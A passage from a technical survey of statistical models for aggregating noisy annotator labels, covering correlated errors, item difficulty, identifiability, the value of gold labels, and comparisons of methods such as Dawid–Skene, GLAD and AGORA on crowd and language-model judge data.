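In the earlier example, half the prompts are harmful, and annotators mislabel the hardest tenth of prompts with probability 0.41 and the rest with probability 0.01. Accuracy contributes 0.2025 to the covariance between two annotators' labels, and shared difficulty contributes 0.0144. The model attributes the full 0.2169 to accuracy, which gives $G = 0.931$ and an estimated error rate of 3.4%, when the true rate is 5%.

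A fourth annotator makes independence testable, because the labels then give fifteen free frequencies and the model has only nine parameters. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* explains that an analyst with more than three tests can add correlation terms to the model and check whether the fit improves. In the example, four annotators split two against two on 3.6% of prompts, while the best-fitting model with a single error rate predicts 0.85%. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, about 36 would split this way, but the model predicts 8 or 9.

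Estimating the correlations is harder than detecting them. The last column below shows the number of parameters if every pair of annotators has its own covariance in each true class.

| Annotators | Free frequencies | Dawid–Skene parameters | Parameters with a covariance for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With four annotators, the label frequencies are enough to estimate at most six of the twelve covariances, so the analyst has to choose which ones to leave out. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says the analyst needs to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from knowing how the tests work. A model of shared difficulty needs far fewer parameters, because a single number can describe the dependence between all pairs.

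### Estimating the correlation from repeated ratings

GLAD gives each prompt its own difficulty parameter, so every new prompt adds another unknown. Adding prompts cannot determine how difficult any one prompt is, but it can show how much difficulty varies across the collection.

The beta-binomial model of Zhang and Martinez estimates that variation for repeated ratings from one language model. Its unknowns are the prevalence, the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the correlation $\rho$ between two ratings of the same item. Only the number of yes ratings matters, so $N$ ratings give $N+1$ possible counts and $N$ free frequencies. Zhang and Martinez prove three results, assuming that the model says yes more often to true positives than to true negatives:

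- If $\rho$ is known, three ratings per item identify the other parameters.
- If $\rho$ is unknown, at least four ratings are necessary, but four are not always enough.
- Five ratings identify all four parameters for almost every set of parameter values.

The proof works with moments. Let $p$ be an item's probability of a yes rating, which varies from item to item. The counts from $N$ ratings contain exactly the information in the first $N$ moments of $p$, meaning the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^N$. Let $m$ be the average yes rate for the item's true class, so that $m$ takes only two values. The second moment is then

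$$E[p^2] = (1-\rho)\,E[m^2] + \rho\,E[m].$$

Since $E[m] = E[p]$, an analyst who knows $\rho$ can solve for $E[m^2]$, and a similar equation gives $E[m^3]$. These three moments determine the two values of $m$, which give the error rates, and the share of items at each value, which gives the prevalence.

If $\rho$ is unknown, each trial value of $\rho$ gives a different solution, and the fourth moment has to choose between them. That condition is a polynomial equation, which can have more than one valid root. Zhang and Martinez found an example:

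| | Prevalence | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Alternative | 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

With four ratings per item, both sets of values predict zero yes ratings on 37.4% of items, one on 7.3%, two on 5.7%, three on 6.8% and four on 42.7%. So a company could not tell from these data whether half or a quarter of its prompts were harmful.

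A fifth rating separates the two solutions in theory, but their predicted frequencies differ by at most about 0.013 percentage points for any count, so telling them apart would take several million prompts with five ratings each. This is consistent with the simulations in the previous section, where the beta-binomial model underestimated error rates at high correlations even with ten ratings. At $\rho = 1$, all ratings of an item are identical, so the parameters cannot be identified however many ratings each item has.

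The theorem also assumes that the yes probabilities within each true class follow a beta distribution. Without some assumption of this kind, no number of ratings would be enough.

### Prompts that fool most annotators

Suppose a harmful prompt reads like a routine chemistry question, and 90% of annotators call it harmless. Five annotators who label it separately are all wrong with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and their majority is wrong with probability 0.99. An easy harmless prompt, on which only 10% of annotators are wrong, produces the same distribution of votes.

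Even if a company could ask its whole pool of annotators about every prompt, it would learn only the share who say yes to each one. If all annotators are equally able, the labels contain no information beyond the distribution of these shares. Suppose that in two data sets, 90% of annotators flag each prompt in one tenth of the data and 10% flag each of the rest. The distributions are the same, but in one of the data sets, 2% of all prompts are disguised harmful ones that only 10% of annotators flag.

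| | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 10% | 12% |
| Miss rate on harmful prompts | 10% | 23% |
| Error correlation $\varphi$ on harmful prompts | 0 | 0.50 |
| Harmful share of prompts that five annotators unanimously call harmless | 0.0002% | 2.2% |

Every possible vote pattern has the same frequency in A and B, however many annotators label each prompt, so we can't tell from the labels whether the annotators' errors are independent or strongly correlated. Dawid–Skene would fit both data sets perfectly and give the values for A in both cases.

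GLAD also rules out data set B if the annotators are competent, because $\beta_i$ is always positive, which keeps their error rates below one half on every item. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function $\theta(x)$ can instead approach 1. If the annotators have ability 1, GLAD would fit the disguised prompt as a fairly easy harmless one, with $\beta_i \approx 2.2$.

Models that subtract difficulty from ability can represent a disguised harmful prompt, but they can't necessarily identify one. If every annotator has ability 1, a harmful prompt of difficulty 3.2 and a harmless prompt of difficulty −1.2 both get "harmless" labels from 90% of annotators. The model can only separate them using the prevalence and its prior on difficulty. The beta-binomial model also allows misleading items, but the assumed shape of the beta distribution determines how many. With an error rate of 10% and $\rho = 0.5$,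 the model implies that annotators are more likely to answer yes than no on about 8% of the truly negative items.

Differences in ability can help. Suppose an expert of ability 3 calls a prompt harmful and four novices of ability 1 call it harmless. If the prompt is harmful, these votes have a probability of up to 0.30, reached at a difficulty of about 3. If it is harmless, their probability is at most 0.014. The ratio is therefore 22 to 1 in favour of "harmful" when each explanation uses its best-fitting difficulty. But a difficulty of 3 is very rare under a standard normal prior, and averaging over that prior reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1. If 10% of prompts are harmful, then under the model this one is still probably harmless. The calculation also assumes that the expert's skill on ordinary prompts carries over to disguised ones.

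### When the crowd defines the true label

Another way to deal with misleading items is to define them away. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, study how to spend a fixed labelling budget when some items are harder than others. Their generalised Dawid–Skene model gives item $i$ a probability $q_i$ that an annotator perceives it as positive, and gives annotator $j$ a probability $p_j$ of reporting what he or she perceives:

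$$\Pr(y_{ij} = \text{yes}) = q_i\,p_j + (1-q_i)(1-p_j).$$

Khetan and Oh measure how clear an item is by $\lambda_i = (2q_i - 1)^2$, where $q_i$ is the probability that an annotator sees item $i$ as positive. An item with $q_i = 0.9$ has $\lambda_i = 0.64$, while a much harder one with $q_i = 0.6$ has $\lambda_i = 0.04$. Even perfectly reliable annotators disagree about the harder item, because each perceives it independently and has a 40% chance of seeing it as negative.

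Khetan and Oh define the true label as the answer that a majority of the whole crowd would give. Assuming that annotators are reliable on average, the true label is yes exactly when $q_i$ is above one half. If $\mu$ is the average of $2p_j - 1$ across the crowd, a randomly chosen annotator errs on item $i$ with probability

$$\theta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mu\,|2q_i - 1|\big),$$

which can never exceed one half. GLAD limits error rates through its formula, whereas this model does so by the definition of the true label. Under Khetan and Oh's definition, the disguised prompts in data set B are simply harmless, so A and B are the same data set.

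This definition makes sense when the company wants to know the crowd's opinion. Khetan and Oh give the example of deciding whether images are suitable for children, and cultural consensus theory makes a similar assumption about the beliefs of a community. The definition is less suitable when a written policy defines harm and annotators can misapply that policy. An algorithm could then recover the crowd's answer almost perfectly and still mislabel every disguised prompt.

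Correlated error can also misdirect the labeling budget. Khetan and Oh's method sends hard items to more annotators, and they show that this gives a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than fixing all the assignments in advance. If annotators report what they perceive 95% of the time, a disguised harmful prompt that 90% of them call harmless has $\lambda_i \approx 0.79$, so the method would treat it as easy and assign it few annotators.

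### Models that fit equally well

Medical statisticians faced a similar problem when modeling dependence between tests. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests it may not be possible to tell which form is right by comparing likelihoods. Their asymptotic results indicate that the problem isn't limited to small samples.

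In the prompt example, suppose five annotators label each prompt, half of the prompts are harmful, and both classes have the same mix of difficulty. Because of this symmetry, the labels determine only the averages of $\theta(1-\theta)$ and of its square. The four difficulty functions below have the same two averages, apart from rounding.

| Difficulty function | Error rate | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
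| 82% of prompts never fool anyone; annotators err on the other 18% with probability 0.23 | 4.3% | 0.20 |
| 90% have error probability 0.01; 10% have 0.41 (the true function) | 5.0% | 0.30 |
| 91% have error probability 0.011; 9% have 0.50 | 5.7% | 0.38 |
| 90% have error probability 0.01; 10% have 0.59 | 6.8% | 0.48 |

All four models predict a unanimous vote on 86.4% of prompts, a four-to-one split on 7.6% and a three-to-two split on 5.9%. An analyst could establish from these frequencies that the errors are correlated, since no model with independent errors and a single error rate fits them. But the correlation could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48, and other difficulty functions might widen that range.

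A sixth annotator adds some information. Six annotators would split three to three on 2.1% of prompts if 82% of prompts are never mislabeled, on 2.8% under the true function, and on 2.9% if the hard prompts have an error probability of 0.5. They would also split on 2.8% if that probability is 0.59, and no number of annotators could distinguish this case from the true one.

Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, compared three latent class models on tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The first was the ordinary independent model. The second gave each patient a normally distributed random effect. The third, which they credit to Albert and Dodd, was a finite mixture model in which some patients get the correct result on every test and the rest can be misdiagnosed. According to their summary of earlier work, random-effect and finite-mixture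 dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

The data were five test results for each of 220 adults in Ghana and 258 children in Uganda. The three models fitted the Ghanaian data about equally well and estimated prevalence at 15% or 16%. In Uganda, all three passed a simulation-based test of fit and estimated prevalence at 47% to 52%. The independent model estimated that one stool examination detects 79% of infections, while the finite mixture model estimated 73%. The choice of model made little difference to these estimates, but nobody knew the true values.

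Koukounari and colleagues therefore simulated data with known answers. In the worst case, they generated results for 250 people from the random-effects model, with 8% of the people infected and no gold standard. The average bias in the sensitivity estimates ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, depending on the test. Prevalence estimates were sometimes far too high, including 12.3% in one simulated data set and 37.5% in another. The three models often agreed while all being wrong, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Fitting the correct model did not solve the problem, because there were too few infected people to provide enough information. All three models fit the data poorly, which gave some warning that the estimates were unreliable.

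### Testing for independence without an answer key

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* uses algebra to look for correlated errors without gold labels. It solves the three-annotator equations exactly and finds that the prevalence is a root of a quadratic. One can write the solution using the covariances $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ between the annotators' labels and the corresponding three-way association $t$:

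$$\pi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 4\,c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}}\right).$$

If the annotators' errors are exactly independent in the sample, the square root equals $\pi(1-\pi)G_1G_2G_3$, and the estimated prevalence is a ratio of whole numbers. The true prevalence is the number of harmful prompts divided by the total, so it is also a ratio of whole numbers. If the errors are correlated, the formula almost always gives an irrational number, which cannot be the true prevalence. The paper calls this test a "nearly perfect" detector of correlated errors.

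The detector is too sensitive to be useful. It tests for a correlation of exactly zero in the sample, which real samples almost never have, even when the annotators are independent. Suppose two annotators each miss 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Their errors would be exactly uncorrelated only if they had 2.5 misses in common, which is impossible. The paper concedes that the result has limited practical use for this reason.

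The detector can also miss a large correlation. When half of the prompts in the prompt example are harmful, the three-way association is zero by symmetry, so the estimated prevalence is exactly one half and no irrational number appears, even though $\varphi$ is 0.30. The paper allows for this exception when the correlations are all equal and the classifiers have equivalent accuracies, as one would expect from similar annotators who find the same prompts hard. Also checking the estimated error rate, which is irrational in this example, would reveal the dependence but raise the same false alarms.

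A more practical proposal uses four classifiers, which form four trios. Each trio gives its own estimates of the prevalence and of its members' accuracies, and large disagreements between trios suggest correlated errors. In experiments on three public classification data sets, these disagreements seemed to be related to the error correlations. The paper also conjectures that if all four trios give consistent estimates, the pairwise and three-way error correlations must be zero.

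The prompt example contradicts this conjecture as the paper words it. If a fourth annotator joins from the same pool, and the sample contains every vote pattern in its expected proportion, the four trios have identical vote patterns. Each trio therefore gives an estimated prevalence of 50% and an error rate of 3.4% for everyone. These estimates agree, but they are all wrong in the same way, and the correlation is still 0.30. The conjecture might survive if it excluded such symmetrical cases, but they arise naturally in labelling because companies often hire similar people and give them the same guidelines.

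Comparing trios also discards information. In this example, the excess of two-to-two splits, 3.6% against a predicted 0.85%, reveals the dependence, but these splits are visible only in all four votes together. An ordinary goodness-of-fit test on all four votes would therefore do better here. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, documents problems with such tests for the standard two-class model. No test based on the labels could separate data sets A and B, because their labels have the same distribution.

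### What gold labels add

Gold labels can distinguish A from B. A prompt that all five annotators call harmless is harmful with probability 2.2% in data set B and almost never in A. If B is the true description, checking about 134 such prompts at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful prompt. Experts who check only the prompts on which annotators disagree will miss most of the evidence, because all five annotators are wrong on 59% of the disguised prompts.

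Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, propose combining gold labels for some items with ordinary labels for all of them. If $V$ is the set of items with gold labels, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_{i \in V} \Pr(z_i, y_i) \prod_{i \notin V} \Pr(y_i).$$

An item with a gold label contributes the joint probability of its true class and its votes to the likelihood, while other items contribute only the probability of their votes, as in Dawid–Skene. In the simulations in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, which cover gold labels assigned at random and gold labels assigned depending on the test results, partial gold labels make it easier to choose between dependence models. NIH's research summary *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that even a small percentage of gold labels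 makes the error estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

Koukounari and colleagues found that gold labels for a small percentage of people were not always enough. With gold labels for half of the people, the specificity estimates had little bias whichever model they fitted. With 20%, sensitivity estimates could still be off by as much as 0.1 when the sample was small and the data came from the random-effects model, though this bias could become negligible with 1,000 people. If 8% of 250 people are infected, verifying a random fifth of the sample would confirm only about four of the 20 infected people. The number of gold labels in the rare class therefore matters more than the overall percentage.

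Zhang and Martinez prove that if a random subset of items has gold labels, two ratings per item are enough to identify the beta-binomial model, compared with five in general without gold labels. On the gold-labelled items, the first rating shows how often the judge errs in each class, and the second shows how often it repeats an error. With gold labels, the proof does not need to assume that the judge says yes more often to positive items than to negative ones, so the method can handle a judge that is systematically wrong.

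Zhang and Martinez tried this on their 42 benchmark settings by revealing the true labels of 10% of the items. In the 35 settings where the judge accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 0.122 to 0.027. In the other seven, it fell from 0.273 to 0.040. These improvements are somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labeled items so that their mix of correct and incorrect answers matched the whole sample.

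Individual item labels did not improve in the same way. Zhang and Martinez measured the probability that the fitted model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the 35 settings, this probability fell from 0.81 to 0.75, partly because the model with gold labels sometimes misidentified the class the judge favoured. In the seven other settings, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.41, still worse than chance.

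More gold labels would make the direction of the ranking more reliable, but they would not separate items that have identical votes. In data set B, gold labels could show that 2.2% of the prompts unanimously voted harmless are harmful, and the model would assign each of them that probability. Finding the harmful ones would require other information, such as the text of the prompts or the votes of better annotators.

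Researchers can also use a few gold labels to test an assumption and then rely on ordinary labels. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) presents a method that corrects for errors in human labels when several people have labelled each text. The method assumes that the errors depend on neither the true label nor the content of the text, which rules out differences in difficulty. Nakamura criticizes other aggregation methods for relying on untestable assumptions, and proposes a test of this one that needs only a few labels made by the researchers themselves.

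All of these methods treat gold labels as correct. Koukounari and colleagues' simulations assume an error-free gold standard, but Zhang and Martinez found that the published labels of some benchmark items were hard to judge. If the disguised prompts that mislead annotators also mislead the expert, the gold labels will contain the same mistakes as the crowd's, and the estimated error correlation will again be too low.

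## Do models with item difficulty recover better labels from real annotators?

Researchers can test aggregation models by fitting each one to crowd labels alone, then counting how many of its inferred labels match gold labels. In the larger comparisons, GLAD is about one percentage point more accurate than majority voting, and most of that gain seems to come from estimating annotators' abilities rather than items' difficulties.

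### Early comparisons

Carpenter wrote about Bayesian models of annotation in a 2008 report, *Multilevel Bayesian Models of Categorical Data Annotation*. Durusau (2011), in *Modeling Item Difficulty for Annotations of Multinomial Classifications*, quotes a blog post in which Carpenter recalls modelling item difficulty with a regression like those used in item-response theory.

Zheng and colleagues published a benchmark of label aggregation methods in 2017, and Paun and colleagues compared Bayesian annotation models, including one with item difficulty, in 2018. According to Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, the first study showed that these models need many labels per item to estimate reliability stably, and the second showed that they tie when annotators are about equally reliable.

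*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) compares methods on 19 real data sets. GLAD's mean accuracy was 83.1%, against 82.0% for majority voting, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.027). But as in GLAD's original experiments, the gain could come from its estimates of annotator ability alone.

*T-Crowd* (2017) separates the effects of ability and difficulty by including ZenCrowd, a variant of Dawid–Skene that gives each annotator a single reliability and has no item difficulty. These are the percentages of wrong labels on its two categorical data sets:

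| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.7 | 20.0 |
| GLAD | 5.0 | 19.1 |
| ZenCrowd | 4.8 | 18.7 |

ZenCrowd did slightly better than GLAD on both. The differences are too small to show that modeling item difficulty does harm, but they are no evidence that it helps.

Differences in how annotators behave can matter more than item difficulty. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, models with a full confusion matrix did best on three data sets where annotators behaved very differently from class to class. GLAD cannot represent this because it gives each annotator a single ability. Estimating ability can also make the labels less accurate. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which Dawid–Skene does worse than majority voting because it puts most of the weight on annotators who are experts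 on only one type of item.

### Same label, different confidence

The gains are small partly because difficulty in GLAD usually changes the model's confidence but not the label. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts (error rates 0.01 and 0.41), half of which are harmful, now suppose that five equally skilled annotators label each prompt, and three call one prompt harmful while two call it harmless.

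If three annotators label an item "harmful" and two do not, majority voting picks "harmful". GLAD does too if every annotator has ability 1, because its log-odds of harm are $3\beta_i - 2\beta_i = \beta_i$, which is always positive.

An independent model with the correct average error rate of 5% gives the label a 95% chance of being right. GLAD, with the priors that Whitehill and colleagues used, estimates $\beta_i \approx 1.03$ from the split vote and gives the label a 74% chance. The label is actually right 60% of the time, because nearly all three-to-two splits occur on hard prompts.

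The table extends this to 10,000 prompts. The last two columns are the numbers of wrong labels that each model would expect.

| Vote | Prompts | Wrong majority labels | Expected by the independent model | Expected by GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 8,642 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 764 | 83 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 3 to 2 | 594 | 240 | 30 | 156 |

All three methods produce the same 10,000 labels, 335 of them wrong, so a benchmark that counts correct labels would give them identical scores. But the independent model's probabilities imply about 30 errors, and GLAD's imply about 160. GLAD is still overconfident, partly because it uses a single best estimate of each prompt's difficulty and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

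Modeling difficulty can change the chosen label when one class is rare. If only 10% of prompts were harmful, the independent model would give a prompt with three harmful votes out of five a 68% chance of being harmful. GLAD would give it 21% and label it harmless. The true probability is 14%, so modeling difficulty corrects the label. Benchmarks with balanced classes are unlikely to show this benefit.

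### How much five votes reveal about one item

The other obstacle is that a few labels give little information about any single item. With equally skilled annotators, GLAD can assign only three different difficulties to the 10,000 prompts, one for each row of the table. Of the prompts with a four-to-one vote, 43% are hard and 57% are easy, but GLAD has to give them all the same $\beta_i$. Abilities are much easier to estimate, because each annotator labels many items.

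*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) shows this on six data sets with gold labels. In RTE, annotators judge whether one sentence implies another. Dopanim contains photographs of lookalike animals, and the two CIFAR sets contain small pictures of everyday objects.

| Data set | Labels per item | Labels per annotator | Majority vote accuracy |
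|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 3 | 201 | 91.2% |
| MusicGenres | 4.2 | 67 | 69.7% |
| Dopanim | 5.0 | 2,603 | 80.8% |
| SentimentPolarity | 5.6 | 137 | 88.5% |
| RTE | 10 | 34 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 200 | 99.2% |

They fitted three exam models, one with difficulty alone, one that added discrimination, and one that also added guessing. They fitted each model twice, once with the gold labels as an answer key and once without, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The ability estimates matched well on every data set except CIFAR-10N. The difficulty estimates matched less well, and the guessing parameters seemed hardest to recover. The two richer models recovered difficulty poorly on CIFAR-10H, even though it has many labels per item. Annotators there are right about 95% of the time, so most pictures probably get too few wrong labels to show how hard they are.

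The item-response models had the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on four of the six data sets, but Wullschleger and colleagues describe the margins over the next-best method as small. The most consistent versions also modeled separately which classes each annotator confuses. On Dopanim, these versions clearly beat those that spread errors evenly over the wrong classes, and Dawid–Skene also did well, so modeling which animals people confuse helped there.

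When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some Dopanim annotators' labels with random ones, the item-response models generally did worse than Dawid–Skene when few annotators were affected and better when many were. All of their models assume that classes are equally common when inferring labels, so modeling difficulty cannot produce the kind of correction it did in the rare-class example.

### Panels of language models

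Ahn compares aggregation methods on panels of five language models that score summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and human scores, on the full data sets and on random subsets of 50 items. MACE estimates how often each annotator answers competently rather than merely filling something in, and it does not include item difficulty.

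| Items scored | Mean score | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| SummEval, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| WMT22, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
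| WMT22, 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.409 |

GLAD is slightly behind Dawid–Skene on the full sets and slightly ahead with 50 items. GLAD's lead on small sets probably has little to do with modeling difficulty. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices have 25 cells per judge, and 86% of the cells contain fewer than five observations when there are 50 summaries. GLAD estimates only one ability per judge. MACE, which has no difficulty parameter, does about as well as GLAD with 50 items.

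AGORA, Ahn's own method, gives each item $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ instead of a difficulty. The probability that judge $j$ gives it a score of at least $k$ is

$$\Pr(y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{jk})}},$$

where $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality and the thresholds $\beta_{jk}$ allow for strict and lenient judges. With only two possible scores, this has the same form as the one-class model that fitted the dentists' X-ray readings best. (Here $\theta_i$ is a quality, not an error probability.)

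AGORA's lead over Dawid–Skene is at most 0.010 on the full sets and between 0.010 and 0.021 with 50 items. Most of its gain over the mean on the two smaller full sets comes from weighting the judges. Giving all judges the same $\alpha$ lowers its score by 0.023 on SummEval and 0.033 on Topical-Chat. The gain shrinks when judges are more alike. With a more even panel of 14 models, AGORA scores 0.577 on SummEval, compared with 0.572 for the plain mean, in line with the ties Paun and colleagues found.

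### Confidence and fit

An aggregation model can be judged on its calibration as well as its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 90% of the labels it gives 90% confidence are correct, for example. A weaker requirement is that it be least confident about the labels that are wrong.

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, test the weaker requirement on 10,000 CIFAR-10H pictures. They rank the labels by each model's confidence and report how many of the least trusted ones are wrong, relative to a random selection. Converted back into counts, one set of their results is:

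| Labels per picture | Wrong among the 100 least trusted: Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Wrong among the 500 least trusted: Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, mostly from the weakest annotators | 79 | 87 | 235 | 275 |
| 1 to 5 | 57 | 77 | 120 | 131 |
| About 50 | 29 | 37 | 65 | 43 |

GLAD is better than Dawid–Skene at finding wrong labels when there are few labels per picture, as one would hope from a model that becomes less confident on hard items. As in Ahn's comparison, though, some of Dawid–Skene's disadvantage may come from sparse data, since here it has to estimate a ten-by-ten confusion matrix for each annotator. With about 50 labels per picture, Dawid–Skene finds more of the errors in the longer list, and Goh and colleagues report that neither model does better than simpler methods.

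The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from a test that uses no gold labels. Han and colleagues fitted 18 models to the labels that five dentists gave to about 4,000 X-rays. They then simulated new data from each fitted model and compared the numbers of positive votes per X-ray and per dentist with the real ones. Only three models reproduced both counts, and all three include item difficulty. Dawid–Skene matched the dentists' individual totals but not the votes per X-ray (p < 0.001), because it predicted too little agreement among the dentists. Adding only item difficulty fixed this (p = 0.22).

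Adding difficulty did not help on their other data set, in which nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence implied another. No model reproduced the votes per item, and adding difficulty to Dawid–Skene made its predictions of left-out labels slightly worse, by about 12 log units, whereas on the X-rays it improved them by about 51. These prediction scores are hard to interpret, though, because on the X-rays a model with difficulty, discrimination and a single ability per dentist scored about 500 log units better than any of the three models that passed the checks, yet failed the check on votes per X-ray.

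The X-ray result is about how dentists' labels coincide, which a model must capture to estimate correlated error. A model could do this better than Dawid–Skene while producing exactly the same labels, as GLAD does in the five-annotator example. Accuracy, F1 and rank correlation wouldn't show the improvement because they score only the final label of each item. Even a model that fits the votes well may estimate joint error wrongly, since models with very different error correlations can fit the same votes equally well.

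A direct test would count how often each pair of annotators is wrong on the same item and compare that with the model's prediction. CIFAR-10H has the gold labels and repeated annotations this requires.

### Dividing error between items and annotators

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, come closer to measuring shared error by asking where annotators' mistakes come from. They divide error into an item part (some items are ambiguous), an annotator part (some people are consistently less accurate) and a situational part (the same person may be tired or distracted on one occasion). In a simplified form of their statistical model, the three add up on the log-odds scale:

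$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{error})}{1 - \Pr(\text{error})} = b + \text{item}_i + \text{annotator}_j + \text{session}_t.$$

Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and reviewed them two months later. Applying the model to these data, with the consensus label taken as the truth, gave standard deviations of 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for sessions, so items accounted for most of the systematic variation.

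If item effects follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that two typical annotators each err on about 20% of the pairs and both err on about 5.5%, compared with 4.1% if their errors were independent. The error correlation $\varphi$ is therefore about 0.08. This estimate is probably too low, because a mistake that most annotators share can become the consensus and then no longer counts as a mistake.

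Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, but Chew and colleagues derived their ambiguity measure from the annotations themselves, so the result is partly circular. Features of the text, such as sentence length and word overlap, barely predicted error.

They then changed the definition of truth, counting an annotation as an error only if the same annotator later rejected it. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for annotators, so items barely differed in difficulty. The annotator figure is very imprecise because there were only four annotators.

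Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretation describes this task better than a single shared truth. A third analysis, of how often annotators accepted one another's labels, supports this less clearly than they suggest. By their criterion, the variance between the people who wrote the labels, and between particular pairs of writer and reviewer, should far exceed the variance between items. The variances were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest, 1.16, was for reviewers, some of whom were stricter than others. The variance for pairs still gives their conclusion some support, because it means that some annotators accepted each other's reasoning more than their general strictness and the difficulty of the items would predict.

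## Which shared errors does a single difficulty score miss, and which models capture them?

GLAD gives each item one number, and a low value pulls every annotator's accuracy towards chance. This suits a blurry photograph that nobody can label well, but it is less suitable for a mixed panel, because crowd workers and doctors may find different prompts hard, and two language models from one company may make nearly identical mistakes.

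### What one number leaves out

Suppose annotators are over-cautious about prompts that mention weapons. Half of all prompts are harmful, and each annotator misses 1% of those. A tenth of the harmless prompts mention weapons, and each annotator wrongly flags these 41% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. With five annotators per prompt, a four-to-one vote for "harmful" is wrong 15% of the time, while a four-to-one vote for "harmless" is wrong less than once in a million.

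If the annotators are equally able, GLAD gives these two votes the same confidence, because its estimate of $\beta_i$ depends on how the votes split, not on which label won. Dawid–Skene, even with the correct error rates for each class, estimates the chance of a wrong "harmful" label at only 0.06%.

A single difficulty score also treats all pairs of equally able annotators alike. The table shows how strongly agreement between two annotators supports their label when each errs on 5% of items and the classes are equally common. The odds that one annotator alone is right are 19 to 1.

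| Two annotators who agree | Error correlation $\varphi$ | Odds that their label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of each other | 0.90 | 21 to 1 |
| Same pool, same hard items | 0.30 | 54 to 1 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 361 to 1 |
| Different pools, different hard items | −0.03 | about 1,000 to 1 |

In the earlier example, each of the two pools finds a different tenth of the prompts hard. In a large panel drawn half from each pool, a model with one difficulty per item would use the average correlation, about 0.13, for every pair. It would then count every agreement as evidence of about 100 to 1, which is twice the correct odds within a pool and a tenth of the correct odds across pools.

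### Difficulty in several dimensions

Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, replace the single number with a list of numbers, $x_i$. Each number stands for a feature that matters to the task, such as the colour or height of the object in a picture. Annotator $j$ sees a noisy version of $x_i$, weighs the features in a personal way, and says yes if the total exceeds a personal threshold:

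$$\Pr(y_{ij} = 1 \mid x_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j}{\sigma_j}\right).$$

The weights $w_j$ describe what the annotator looks at, the threshold $\tau_j$ describes a bias towards yes or no, and the noise $\sigma_j$ describes carelessness or poor eyesight. The values of $x_i$ cluster around −1 in every dimension for one class and around +1 for the other. An item close to an annotator's dividing line is hard for that annotator but may be easy for someone who looks at another feature.

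To test their model, Welinder and colleagues showed people 200 pictures of Greebles from two classes that differed in both height and colour. They told some annotators to classify by height and others by colour. The model, fitted only to the yes/no labels, recovered two clusters of annotators that matched the two instructions. It also found a few colour annotators who had misread an ambiguous instruction and reversed their answers.

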